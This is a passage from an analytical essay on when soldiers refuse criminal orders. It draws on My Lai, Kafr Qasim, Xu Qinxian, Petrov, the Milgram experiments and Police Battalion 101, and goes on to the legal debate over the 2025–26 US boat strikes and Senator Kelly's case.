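Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small scout helicopter with his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and his door gunner, Lawrence Colburn. They belonged to an aviation battalion supporting the infantry, and their job was to fly low enough to draw enemy fire. Colburn told HistoryNet that they saw women, children and old people walking out of the village, and later found the same people dead or dying on the road.

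Thompson marked some of the wounded with smoke so that soldiers would treat them. He had no radio link to the infantry, so he called a gunship above him, and its crew relayed his messages through a second gunship to the task force. By 9:45 his request for medical help had turned into a report of eight or nine bodies with military equipment, and Barker sent Medina to collect the equipment. Medina shot a woman near the smoke, as he later admitted. According to Colburn, Thompson's crew were hovering about 20 metres away and saw a captain kick her, step back and fire. They had already flown back to people they had marked and found them dead, and had begun to think that their smoke was getting people killed.

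Colburn said the crew understood at this moment that Americans were murdering civilians, and that they landed at the ditch afterwards. The inquiry, which pieced together the times from many witnesses, put the first landing there earlier, between 9:15 and 9:30. Some of the people in the ditch were still alive, and Thompson asked a sergeant how he could help them. The sergeant answered that the only way was to kill them, and Thompson thought he was joking. As the helicopter left, Andreotta saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch.

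Later in the morning the crew noticed faces in the entrance of an earth bunker and American soldiers walking towards it. Thompson landed between the soldiers and the bunker. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers, then went to speak to the lieutenant in charge, who outranked him. The lieutenant said the only way to get the people out was with a hand grenade. Thompson told him to keep his men where they were, walked to the bunker without drawing his pistol and beckoned the people out. His helicopter was full, so he asked a friend who was flying one of the gunships to land and carry them to safety, which took two or three trips. The inquiry found that 12 to 16 people were rescued, while Colburn said there were about ten.

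Journalists have often made this confrontation sound more violent than it was. Democracy Now! introduced a 2006 interview with Colburn by saying that the crew pointed their guns at fellow soldiers, and CBS News' *Return to My Lai* says Thompson ordered Colburn to aim his machine gun at them. Colburn told HistoryNet that nobody pointed a weapon at anybody. He aimed his own at the ground and waved to one of the soldiers, who waved back. Decades later he still did not know whether he would have fired.

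It is also unclear which officer Thompson faced at the bunker. He picked out Calley in a line-up in 1969, but the inquiry thought the officer was probably Brooks. If so, Brooks proposed the grenade not long after receiving Medina's order to stop killing.

Thompson then landed at the ditch a second time. Andreotta climbed in among the bodies and found a boy, and the crew flew him to a hospital in Quang Ngai. According to the inquiry, Colburn and Andreotta told Thompson that others in the ditch were alive, but the helicopter had room for only one more person. Colburn later remembered that the rest had seemed dead. Survivors have since told him that they lay at the bottom of the pile until sunset and then crawled out.

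### Did the crew stop the massacre?

The crew's messages may have helped to end the killing, but most of the victims were dead before the order to stop came. This makes it doubtful that the three men halted the massacre, as CBS News says they did. Between 10:30 and 10:45 Major Charles Calhoun, the task force's operations officer, radioed Medina to stop the killing, and Medina passed the order to all his platoons. Medina assumed that Thompson had complained about the shooting of the woman. Calhoun could not make clear to the inquiry whether he had acted on that complaint or on several signs that something was wrong.

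Shortly before noon Thompson returned to base and reported what he had seen to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Colburn recalls him throwing down his flight helmet and swearing he would never fly again. Other airmen confirmed the report, and people present heard the word "murder" and estimates of more than 100 dead. Watke told Barker, who sent Medina another order, to make sure there was no unnecessary killing or burning. That afternoon C Company rounded up another 50 to 75 villagers and let most of them go, perhaps partly because of Thompson. But it kept eight to ten of the men, and by evening South Vietnamese police had killed several suspects in front of American soldiers.

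The inquiry concluded that C Company had killed at least 175 to 200 people, only three or four of them confirmed Viet Cong. It called this figure conservative because the count included only killings that American witnesses had described and corroborated. The army's criminal investigators compared My Lai's population before and after the attack and estimated that 347 residents had died, not counting people from the surrounding hamlets. In the hamlet of My Khe, a platoon of B Company may have killed as many as 90 more. The total for the whole village may have exceeded 400, and CBS News puts it at up to 500.

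### The men who took no part

Colburn estimated that about a third of the men on the ground took part in the massacre, and said that none of the others tried to stop it. His estimate is rough because he was not with them, but the inquiry also found that many men in both companies had committed no crime.

At least one soldier may have refused openly. Colburn, who seems to have heard the story from others, tells of a man at the ditch who threw down his weapon and said he would not go on shooting. Calley pointed a gun at him and threatened him with a court martial. The man told him to go ahead, then walked away. If the account is accurate, this was the kind of refusal the law demands, but Calley still had other men to do the shooting.

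The company's only casualty was Private Herbert Carter, who shot himself in the foot. The narrator of a documentary broadcast by Democracy Now! says Carter did it to avoid taking part. The inquiry recorded it as an accident with a jammed pistol. Several men in the squad testified that soldiers had used the same pistol to kill wounded villagers, including a child of four or five. The inquiry's version has better support, although a man who shot himself on purpose would also have called it an accident.

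Declining to shoot did little to protect villagers because a few soldiers could carry out the killing. The inquiry believed that only ten men of B Company took part directly at My Khe, where 90 people may have died. Even if the soldiers guarding a group of villagers did not want to shoot them, other soldiers still could.

No member of either company reported the crimes. According to the inquiry, the men of C Company kept silent because so many of them were implicated and their officers seemed to approve. The army's rules were also little help to a soldier who wanted to report, because they required him to inform his commanding officer but didn't cover what to do if that officer had taken part.

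Thompson, by contrast, was outside the infantry's chain of command and had no order to refuse. He also had his own aircraft, a crew who agreed with him, and a separate commander to report to. These advantages do not fully explain what he did, because two other outsiders walked through the hamlet with C Company and did nothing. Sergeant Ronald Haeberle, a photographer, and Specialist Jay Roberts, a reporter, came from the brigade's information office. The inquiry noted that they could have reported the crimes without the fear of retaliation that other enlisted men had. Roberts instead wrote an article praising the operation. Haeberle kept his colour photographs of the dead and sold them to a publisher late in 1969, after leaving the army.

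### Concealment from company to division

Medina told his superiors that artillery and helicopters had killed 20 to 28 civilians. He instructed his men not to discuss the operation, and advised one of them not to write to his congressman until the investigation was over. Someone at the headquarters above him altered a report that C Company had killed 69 Viet Cong inside My Lai. In the new version, artillery had killed them 600 metres outside the hamlet. Barker later wrote an account of a hard-fought battle that never took place.

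Watke believed Barker was lying when he said he could find nothing to support Thompson's story, but Watke waited until ten that night to tell his own battalion commander. The division's generals did not learn of the allegations until the next day. By then Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander, had cancelled Henderson's order to send a company back to My Lai to count the dead. Koster then told Henderson to investigate, although Henderson commanded the accused brigade.

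Henderson interviewed Thompson and two other airmen. He complimented 30 to 40 infantrymen on their performance and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. He reported to his superiors that Thompson was the only man who had seen anything unusual. In April the South Vietnamese district chief passed on an allegation that American troops had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. Henderson dismissed such claims as propaganda in a two-page report. In the findings that Digital History reproduces, Peers and his colleagues acknowledged that the generals probably thought they were hiding 20 to 28 accidental deaths. They also found that many witnesses were eager to talk, and that any serious attempt to question them at the time would have revealed the massacre.

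Ronald Ridenhour, a Vietnam veteran, gathered evidence on his own about rumours of a massacre and wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March 1969. According to *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976), the inquiry might never have happened without his letter. Peers named 30 people as involved in the massacre or its concealment, but a court martial convicted only one of them, Calley.

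Thompson received death threats and found mutilated animals on his doorstep. According to Democracy Now!, a member of Congress told him he was the only American who should be punished over My Lai. The army gave Thompson, Colburn and Andreotta the Soldier's Medal in 1998, thirty years after Andreotta died in action.

### The other platoons at Kafr Qasim

On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, Colonel Issachar Shadmi brought forward the nightly curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border from 9 p.m. to 5 p.m., The Jerusalem Post reports. According to Palquest, a Border Police sergeant told the mayor of Kafr Qasim about the change at 4:30 p.m., when hundreds of villagers were still away at work. *'Bad apple' narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre* (Rothschild, 2013) reports that Major Shmuel Malinki, whose men had to enforce the curfew, asked Shadmi what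 to do with people who broke it. Shadmi answered with an Arabic blessing for the dead, and Malinki ordered his officers to shoot to kill.

Rothschild writes that only one of the eight officers, Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, carried out the order. His platoon stopped villagers at the entrance to Kafr Qasim as they came home from the fields, and shot 49 of them dead. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery recalled for Web of Stories that local commanders elsewhere realised the farmers could not have known about the curfew, and escorted them home.

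Some of these commanders disobeyed more openly than others. *Kafr Qasim massacre*, an encyclopedia entry, names Yehuda Frankental as one who refused on his own initiative, but says that another officer did not refuse directly. The villagers were equally safe under either man, because a platoon commander could order his men to hold their fire. At the trial, Dahan claimed that he had had no choice. The judges rejected this partly because other commanders with the same orders had realised that they must disobey.

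It is well established that most of the officers did not apply the order, but the details are less certain. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* counts units instead of officers, and reports that two out of three ignored the order. The encyclopedia entry states that nobody was shot in the other villages under Shadmi's control, but Avnery, in *Publishing the story of the massacre at Kafr Qasim*, remembers casualties in one of them. Much of the testimony was also given long afterwards. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Nimrod Lampert, who was 22 at the time, told Haaretz more than fifty years later that the order had been to "murder people in cold blood". Farmers were walking home to the other villages too, but no one can say how many people would have died if all eight officers had obeyed.

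### General Xu Qinxian, 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded China's 38th Group Army. On 18 May 1989, while protesters filled Tiananmen Square, his superiors summoned him from hospital and ordered him to send 15,000 soldiers into Beijing by 20 May to enforce martial law, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives his testimony about the meeting from his 1990 trial.

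Xu said this was a mass political movement and the government should deal with it mainly by political means. If it had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He asked how soldiers could carry out such a task when good and bad people were mixed in the crowd, and said that whoever did it might become "a sinner of history". When his superiors insisted, he replied that they had appointed him and could also dismiss him.

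He then passed the order by secure telephone to Wang Fuyi, the 38th's political commissar, adding that he disagreed with it. Wang testified that Xu also said he could not command the operation. Xu told the judges he had thought his troops should carry out the order, but that he was unwilling to take part himself. The army went in without him. On 3 and 4 June, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu went to prison for five years and spent the rest of his life in exile in Shijiazhuang, according to Wikipedia's *Xu Qinxian*.

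Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* has a misleading title, because according to this record nobody at the meeting ordered Xu to kill anyone. Moving troops into a city under martial law is not obviously a crime, and he did not claim that it was. He thought it would end in bloodshed, and it did. Legally, he was closer to Major Pfaff, the German officer who would not work on military software, than to a soldier told to shoot prisoners.

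The evidence for what Xu said is unusually good. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that a six-hour video of his trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, and Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990, ten months after the refusal. The evidence for his motives is weaker, because he faced prison and had reason to play down his defiance, while the superiors who testified against him had reason to exaggerate it. For example, he denied saying that it was improper to issue the order in the Party's name. The prosecutor claimed that he had seriously disrupted the deployment, but Xu insisted that he had not obstructed it.

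### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had not been given an order that he could refuse, but he had to judge the warning and report to superiors who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm.

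In later interviews, Stanislav Petrov explained that he had judged the missile warning false because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed a launch. He admitted he had not been sure. Investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

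The story became public only in the 1990s, after a retired Soviet general described it, and much of the detail comes from Petrov himself. The false alarm is well attested, but we can only guess what he prevented. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Still, unlike most artillery crews shelling a farmhouse on false intelligence, he had enough independent knowledge to doubt what he was told.

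### Which acts saved lives?

| Who | Act | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, Colburn and Andreotta | Intervention, then reporting | About 11 to 17 by rescue; perhaps more through their messages and report |
| The soldier at the ditch (second-hand account) | Refusal | None known |
| Other infantrymen at My Lai | Abstention | None known |
| Ridenhour | Reporting, a year later | None at My Lai; his letter led to the inquiry |
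| Platoon commanders near Kafr Qasim | Refusal or abstention | Probably many; nobody can count them |
| Xu Qinxian | Refusal to command, after passing on the order | None known |
| Petrov | None of the four; he disbelieved a warning | Possibly a vast number, possibly none |

High rank did not make a refusal more effective. Xu led an army, but he had already passed on the order, and his superiors could replace him within hours. The platoon commanders in 1956 had far less power, but their refusals were effective because no one else was there to give the order to fire when the farmers came home. Calley could carry on without the man who walked away from the ditch, as the Chinese army could without Xu. Calley would have found it harder to continue if more men had walked away, though ten willing men were enough to carry out the killings at My Khe.

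## How often do people refuse, and what stops them?

Nobody has measured how often soldiers refuse criminal orders. Armies keep no count of refusals, and a man who fires over prisoners' heads leaves no record. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, from former policemen whom prosecutors questioned decades after the Second World War, and from surveys that ask soldiers what they would do. In the best-known experiment and the best-documented massacre, most people did what they were told although refusing was safe. But the share who refused varied widely with the circumstances, including some as ordinary as whether the person in charge had left the room.

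### Orders in a laboratory

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited people from around New Haven, nearly all of them men, for what he said was a memory study. Each participant acted as a teacher and had to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version he sat in the next room, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, later screamed, and after 330 volts stopped responding. Whenever the participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat told him to continue. If he kept hesitating, the final instruction was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

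Milgram described about twenty versions of the experiment in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). These are the ones that bear most on refusal:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, experimenter beside the participant | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room as the participant | 16 of 40 |
| Participant had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
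| Experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| A fellow teacher pressed the switches while the participant did another task | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |

In the version with two rebels, the participant sat between two actors playing fellow teachers. One actor stopped at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on alone. All but four participants eventually refused. Most of those who refused said afterwards that they would have stopped anyway, which is hard to believe given how many people went on when they had no such example.

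When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some participants told him they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the lowest switch. This abstention worked because he couldn't see them. Participants resisted less when a fellow teacher pressed the switches. Almost all of them kept reading out word pairs or doing similar work while the other person gave the shocks.

Later researchers have found faults in Milgram's experiment. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script and argued with people who were trying to leave. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed his unpublished records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey than those who doubted it. The 65 per cent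 obedience rate therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger because a scientist told them to.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute that Milgram's experiment was about orders. Participants usually complied when the experimenter said that the study required them to go on, but tended to refuse when he told them they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher conclude that people continued because they identified with the scientific project. If they are right, an officer who persuades his men that a massacre serves a worthy cause may meet fewer refusals than one who merely orders it.

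Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2006 and published the results in 2009. To spare participants distress, he stopped everyone before they could go beyond 150 volts. Of his 40 participants, 28 were willing to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in the original. A Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people went as far as 150 volts. The basic result has held up fairly well across half a century, at least for the first third of the switches.

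The finding about peers has held up less clearly. Burger had some participants watch another teacher refuse at 90 volts before they took over, and 19 of 30 still continued, not significantly fewer than among participants who saw no one refuse. But Burger used only one rebel, who stopped before the learner had demanded to be let out, while Milgram used two, who stopped later, when the learner's protests had given them an obvious reason. It may take more than one person to make refusal seem normal, or the refusal may have to come when the people watching are already uneasy.

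Some differences between Milgram's laboratory and combat made refusal easier, and others made it harder. His participants risked nothing by leaving and had known the experimenter for only a few minutes, whereas a soldier who refuses risks prison and has to go on living with his comrades. But the participants also had no training in when to refuse, and they believed that a respectable university had approved the procedure. The percentages therefore don't predict how many soldiers would shoot prisoners. Comparing the versions of the experiment is more useful, because it shows how obedience can change with the situation when the people giving and receiving the orders are otherwise alike.

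### A battalion with permission to refuse

On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and shoot the women, children and old people. The battalion had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. Trapp was close to tears, and he made the unusual offer to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his company commander berated him until Trapp intervened. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward.

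Christopher Browning, an American historian, reconstructed that day in *Ordinary Men* (1992). More men got out of the shooting as it went on. Some asked their sergeants for other work, some hid or wasted time searching houses they had already searched, and some deliberately missed. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or gave up, while the rest continued until about 1,500 people were dead.

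Browning thinks the strongest pressure came from the other men. Somebody had to do the shooting, so anyone who stepped out was leaving an unpleasant job to his comrades and seemed to be reproaching them for doing it. Those who did step out usually said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. This made their refusal easier for the others to accept, but gave the others no reason to stop.

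Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who ran a family timber business in Hamburg, was more explicit. He said that he would not take part in an action in which defenceless women and children were shot. The massacre went ahead, but his superiors had him escort the men selected for labour instead, and Trapp later helped him get a transfer home.

The killing became easier for the battalion afterwards. In August, at Łomazy, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. Much of the battalion's later work was forcing people onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp, so most of the policemen never saw the deaths. Fewer tried to avoid these duties. When the officers later needed small firing squads, they generally found enough volunteers.

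This account rests on the testimony of 210 former members of the battalion, whom West German prosecutors questioned in the 1960s. The men had good reason to play down what they had done and exaggerate their reluctance, so Browning's estimate of how many dropped out could be too high. They had no such reason to invent Trapp's offer, because it contradicted the excuse that they had been forced to kill. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied many of the same interrogations, argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed mainly because they hated Jews and believed the killing was right. If so, the battalion is weaker evidence about conformity, because men who approved of the killing had no reason to refuse. Under either explanation, permission to refuse did not lead many men to do so.

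In *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), the American historian David Kitterman collected documented cases of Germans who refused to execute Jews, other civilians or prisoners of war. He found no proven case in which the authorities killed someone for refusing. In more than half of the cases, he found no harmful consequence. Others were reprimanded or threatened, lost a promotion, or were transferred to another unit. Nikolaus Hornig, a lieutenant, received the harshest treatment. He refused to shoot Soviet prisoners and had taught his men that German military law allowed them to refuse criminal orders. He spent the rest of the war under arrest in the Buchenwald concentration camp.

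Most of Kitterman's cases came from post-war investigations, so a refuser who died in the war or whom nobody remembered would be missing. But defence lawyers had good reason to look for a man shot for refusing, since such a case would have supported a plea of duress, and they failed to find a convincing one. German military courts did have thousands of soldiers executed, mainly for desertion and undermining morale, so a policeman ordered to shoot civilians may have sincerely believed that refusing carried the same penalty. The punishment people expect for refusing therefore matters as well as the actual punishment, and few of the men at Józefów could have known how mild the usual consequences were.

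### What soldiers say they would do

In the autumn of 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and, for the first time, asked about battlefield ethics. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. About a tenth admitted to mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems or reported high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

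The questionnaire asked whether soldiers would report a comrade, not whether they would refuse an order, and a soldier may find it harder to inform on a friend than to refuse to do wrong himself. The team also concentrated on units that saw a lot of fighting, so the figures don't describe the whole force. They do give some idea of how strong loyalty was, since nearly half the soldiers would not say that they would report a killing, even though the questionnaire was anonymous and they risked nothing by saying so.

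Training may shift these attitudes. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011, *The Lancet*) followed an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film clips to discuss ethical problems with their soldiers. The share willing to report unethical behaviour rose from 36 to 59 per cent, and the share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14 to 5 per cent. The study had no control group, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so the training may not explain all of the change.

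*The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), a study for the Red Cross by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, drew on interviews with combatants in Bosnia, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Most of them accepted that civilians deserve protection, but they found reasons why the rule did not apply to them, such as what the enemy had done first, and they followed their group and their commanders. The study recommended that armies rely less on moral persuasion and more on clear orders, training and punishment.

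*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), by Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn, partly corrected this advice. It covered the Australian and Philippine armies as well as looser armed groups in countries such as Mali and South Sudan. Terry and McQuinn found that fighters hold back more reliably when restraint is part of how they see themselves, and that comrades can teach this as effectively as formal instruction. Neither study counted refusals. An army can behave well because its commanders give decent orders and its soldiers obey them, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what the same soldiers would do under a commander like Medina.

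In June 2025, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US service members. About four in five understood that they must disobey an unlawful order, and 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The researchers also asked them to say in their own words what they would refuse to do, and the most common answer, given by 26 per cent, was harming civilians.

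These results make it unlikely that ignorance of the rule is the main obstacle in the US forces. They are much weaker evidence of how the same people would behave. When Milgram described his experiment to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked when they would stop, all of them predicted that they would disobey before the end. Carpenter and Santoso's respondents also came up with their own examples, and people naturally think of obvious crimes. Three months later, American forces began to receive orders that many lawyers called murder, although the government said they were lawful.

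### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people, whom the government described as members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Drones carried out the attacks that followed, according to Just Security. By late September 2026, at least 70 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific had killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *UN Expert Says Trump 'Murder' Spree at Sea*.

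The government says it is acting in self-defence against drug cartels it has designated terrorist organisations. In October 2025 President Donald Trump notified Congress that the strikes were part of a "non-international armed conflict", the legal term for a war between a state and an organised armed group. If this is correct, American forces may kill the cartels' fighters as they would enemy soldiers, without first trying to arrest them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military had "lawyers on lawyers" and all the authority it needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

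The main legal support for the boat strikes is a classified opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. Two sources told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion treats the drugs as the military target because selling them pays for the cartels' operations. On this theory, the people on board are incidental casualties, and proportionality would govern how many of them the military may kill. The opinion also relies on the White House's own declarations as evidence that an armed conflict exists, according to The New Republic's *Trump Boat Bombings Darken as Secret Memo Reveals Holes in Legal Case*, citing New York Times reporting.

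Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejects every part of this. In *Killing "narco-terrorists" at sea* (Saul, 2026), published in September, he concludes that the strikes are "serial extrajudicial killings". In his view, the United States has no right of self-defence because the cartels have not mounted an armed attack on it, and deaths from drugs that users may take months later don't count as one. Without an armed conflict, the law of ordinary policing applies, which forbids killing suspected smugglers who threaten nobody's life. Saul also finds reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were the crime against humanity of murder, as Truthout's *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law* recounts.

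Many American lawyers agree that the strikes are illegal, though not all of them use Saul's label. Russell (2026) argues in *Command and Consequence* that a president's orders cannot override the limits Congress has set or the constitutional right to due process. Most of these objections depend on whether there is a war. If there is, the drone operator may have killed an enemy fighter. Otherwise he has probably committed murder, even though the video from the drone would look the same.

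Two men reportedly survived the first missile of the first attack, and the military struck the wreckage again and killed them. Common Dreams reported that the White House defended the admiral in charge, Frank Bradley, and said he had the authority to order the second strike. But both the laws of war and peacetime law protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so the government's claim of an armed conflict cannot justify killing helpless survivors. If the men were helpless, the order was close to Patzig's order to fire on the lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*, and to the Pentagon manual's example of an order that troops must refuse. The officers watching the wreckage on their screens could judge whether the men were helpless much better than they could judge whether the United States was at war with a gang.

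### When the lawyers say yes

Suppose a drone operator receives an order to sink the next boat. He thinks the people on board are civilians, but his commander tells him the Justice Department has approved the strikes.

If the operator refuses, a court martial may try him for disobedience. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* explains that he should win if the strike was illegal. But the judge will start by presuming it was lawful, and the prosecution can cite an opinion from the government's most authoritative legal office. That opinion does not bind a military judge, but the judge may still decide, as in Lieutenant Watada's case, that whether the country is at war is a political question for the president and Congress. The operator would then lose without a ruling on whether the strike was legal.

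Obeying is safer than refusing, at least in American courts. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* describes how relying on an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel protects people from federal prosecution, because the government can hardly jail them for doing what its own lawyers said was legal. Three sources told Reuters, in *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops*, that the boat-strike opinion makes the troops' immunity clear. Wendel's *Golden Shields* compares such advice to a pardon issued in advance.

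The opinion also affects the duty to refuse. An operator can reasonably say that he is not a lawyer and that the people whose job is to know the law approved the order. After Kafr Qasim, the Israeli judges held that the duty to refuse does not cover illegality that only a lawyer could detect, and here even the lawyers disagree. So it is quite possible that Saul is right about the strikes and that most of the people who carried them out still had no legal duty to refuse.

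Saul's charge of crimes against humanity would change this under the Rome Statute, which treats any order to commit such crimes as manifestly unlawful. But the United States has not joined the Statute, and its courts would not apply that clause. An operator would also have to know that he was taking part in an attack on civilians, even though his superiors kept telling him the targets were enemy fighters. In November 2025, UN human rights experts put the duty more cautiously, saying that officers should refuse orders that are "a manifest violation of the law" (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2025).

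This is a serious gap in the rule, because a government that wants to commit a crime can ask its lawyers for an opinion, and a plausible opinion makes the crime less manifest to everyone below. Dan Maurer, a retired army lawyer, makes a similar complaint about a separate opinion on military action in Venezuela, arguing in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) that lawyers who are motivated to "get to yes" write unreliable advice. The operator cannot check the reasoning in the opinion on the boat strikes, because it is secret. Members of Congress read it in November 2025, and one senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

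Soldiers could not function if each of them had to reach his own view on whether an armed conflict existed. Privates on both sides in Kuwait in 1991 relied on their governments for that. Senior officers and military lawyers are better placed to refuse, because they have the time and training to question the legal advice before anyone launches a drone. According to Just Security, lawyers inside the Defense Department tried to push back. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who headed the command responsible for the strikes, had questioned their legality and left his post early, though he did not publicly say why. Like Xu Qinxian, he could be replaced, and the strikes continued.

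The protection for those who obey has limits too. An opinion from Washington does not bind foreign or international courts, and a later administration might withdraw it. Maurer's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026) is a guide to the choices future prosecutors would face. The killing of the survivors would be an obvious first case, because a general opinion about attacking boats may not cover a second missile fired at men in the water.

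### The case of Senator Kelly

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not name any specific order. Trump called this "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Federal prosecutors sought charges against the six, but a grand jury in Washington declined to indict them, according to Cole, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*.

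Hegseth had another way to punish Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, because Kelly is a retired navy captain who still draws a military pension. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could have reduced his retirement rank and pay. In the censure letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of counselling troops to refuse "particular operations" that Kelly had called illegal, rather than just teaching them the law. Kelly sued. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon issued a preliminary injunction blocking the punishment, ruling that Kelly was likely to win his claim that the punishment violated his freedom of speech.

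The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 7 May. Its lawyers relied on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the conviction of an army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. They said that Kelly's statements, taken together, showed he intended to encourage disobedience to lawful orders. Judge Nina Pillard got the government's lawyer to concede that Kelly had never used those words, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede*. She added that the navy's own academy teaches the duty to refuse illegal orders. Two judges seemed ready to rule for Kelly, while the third was more sympathetic to the government, according to Cole (2026), *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From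 Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

Hegseth's argument has some basis. The video appeared during a public quarrel about the boat strikes and the use of troops in American cities, and many viewers probably understood which orders the speakers had in mind. A sergeant who refused a lawful order because a senator had seemed to encourage it could endanger other people. However, the National Institute of Military Justice (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting Kelly, points out that his statement of the law was true and that there was no evidence of any effect on the troops. If Carpenter and Santoso's survey is right, most troops already knew the rule. They were less likely to know whether it applied to the boat strikes, and they could not have learned that from the video.

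The courts have not settled that question either. Leon ruled on a retired officer's speech, and the appeal judges can decide the case without saying whether any strike was legal or whether a serving officer could have made the same video. Kelly's victory offers little comfort to a drone operator who has watched the secretary of defense try to demote a senator for describing a duty that the armed forces themselves teach. He may conclude that he would be treated worse for acting on it. Leon cited former senior officers who said that retired colleagues were already keeping quiet for fear of reprisals. Saul objected that the government had penalised people who called for disobedience to illegal orders, "rather than those who allegedly committed unlawful killings".

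Private advice may be more useful than a video to a soldier with doubts. The institute's Orders Project puts service members in touch with independent military lawyers. Its website warns that orders are strongly presumed to be legal. The project can help someone who learns of a mission days in advance, but not a gunner who has only seconds to decide.

### Peers, distance, clarity and cost

Of the four influences, the evidence is strongest for peers, who can encourage refusal or discourage it. In one version of Milgram's experiment, most participants stopped after two peers refused to continue, whereas in Battalion 101 the men who kept shooting made it shameful to step out. The first people to refuse therefore do more good by saying that the act is wrong than by pleading weak nerves, because others can adopt a reason more easily than an excuse. Their refusal can only influence others who hear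 about it.

People refuse more readily when the victim is close and the authority is far away. Both conditions held for the platoon commanders around Kafr Qasim, who could see farmers walking home and did not have Major Malinki standing beside them. By contrast, a drone operator who attacks a boat sees the people on board as shapes on a screen, while his superiors can speak to him throughout the attack and may be watching the same picture.

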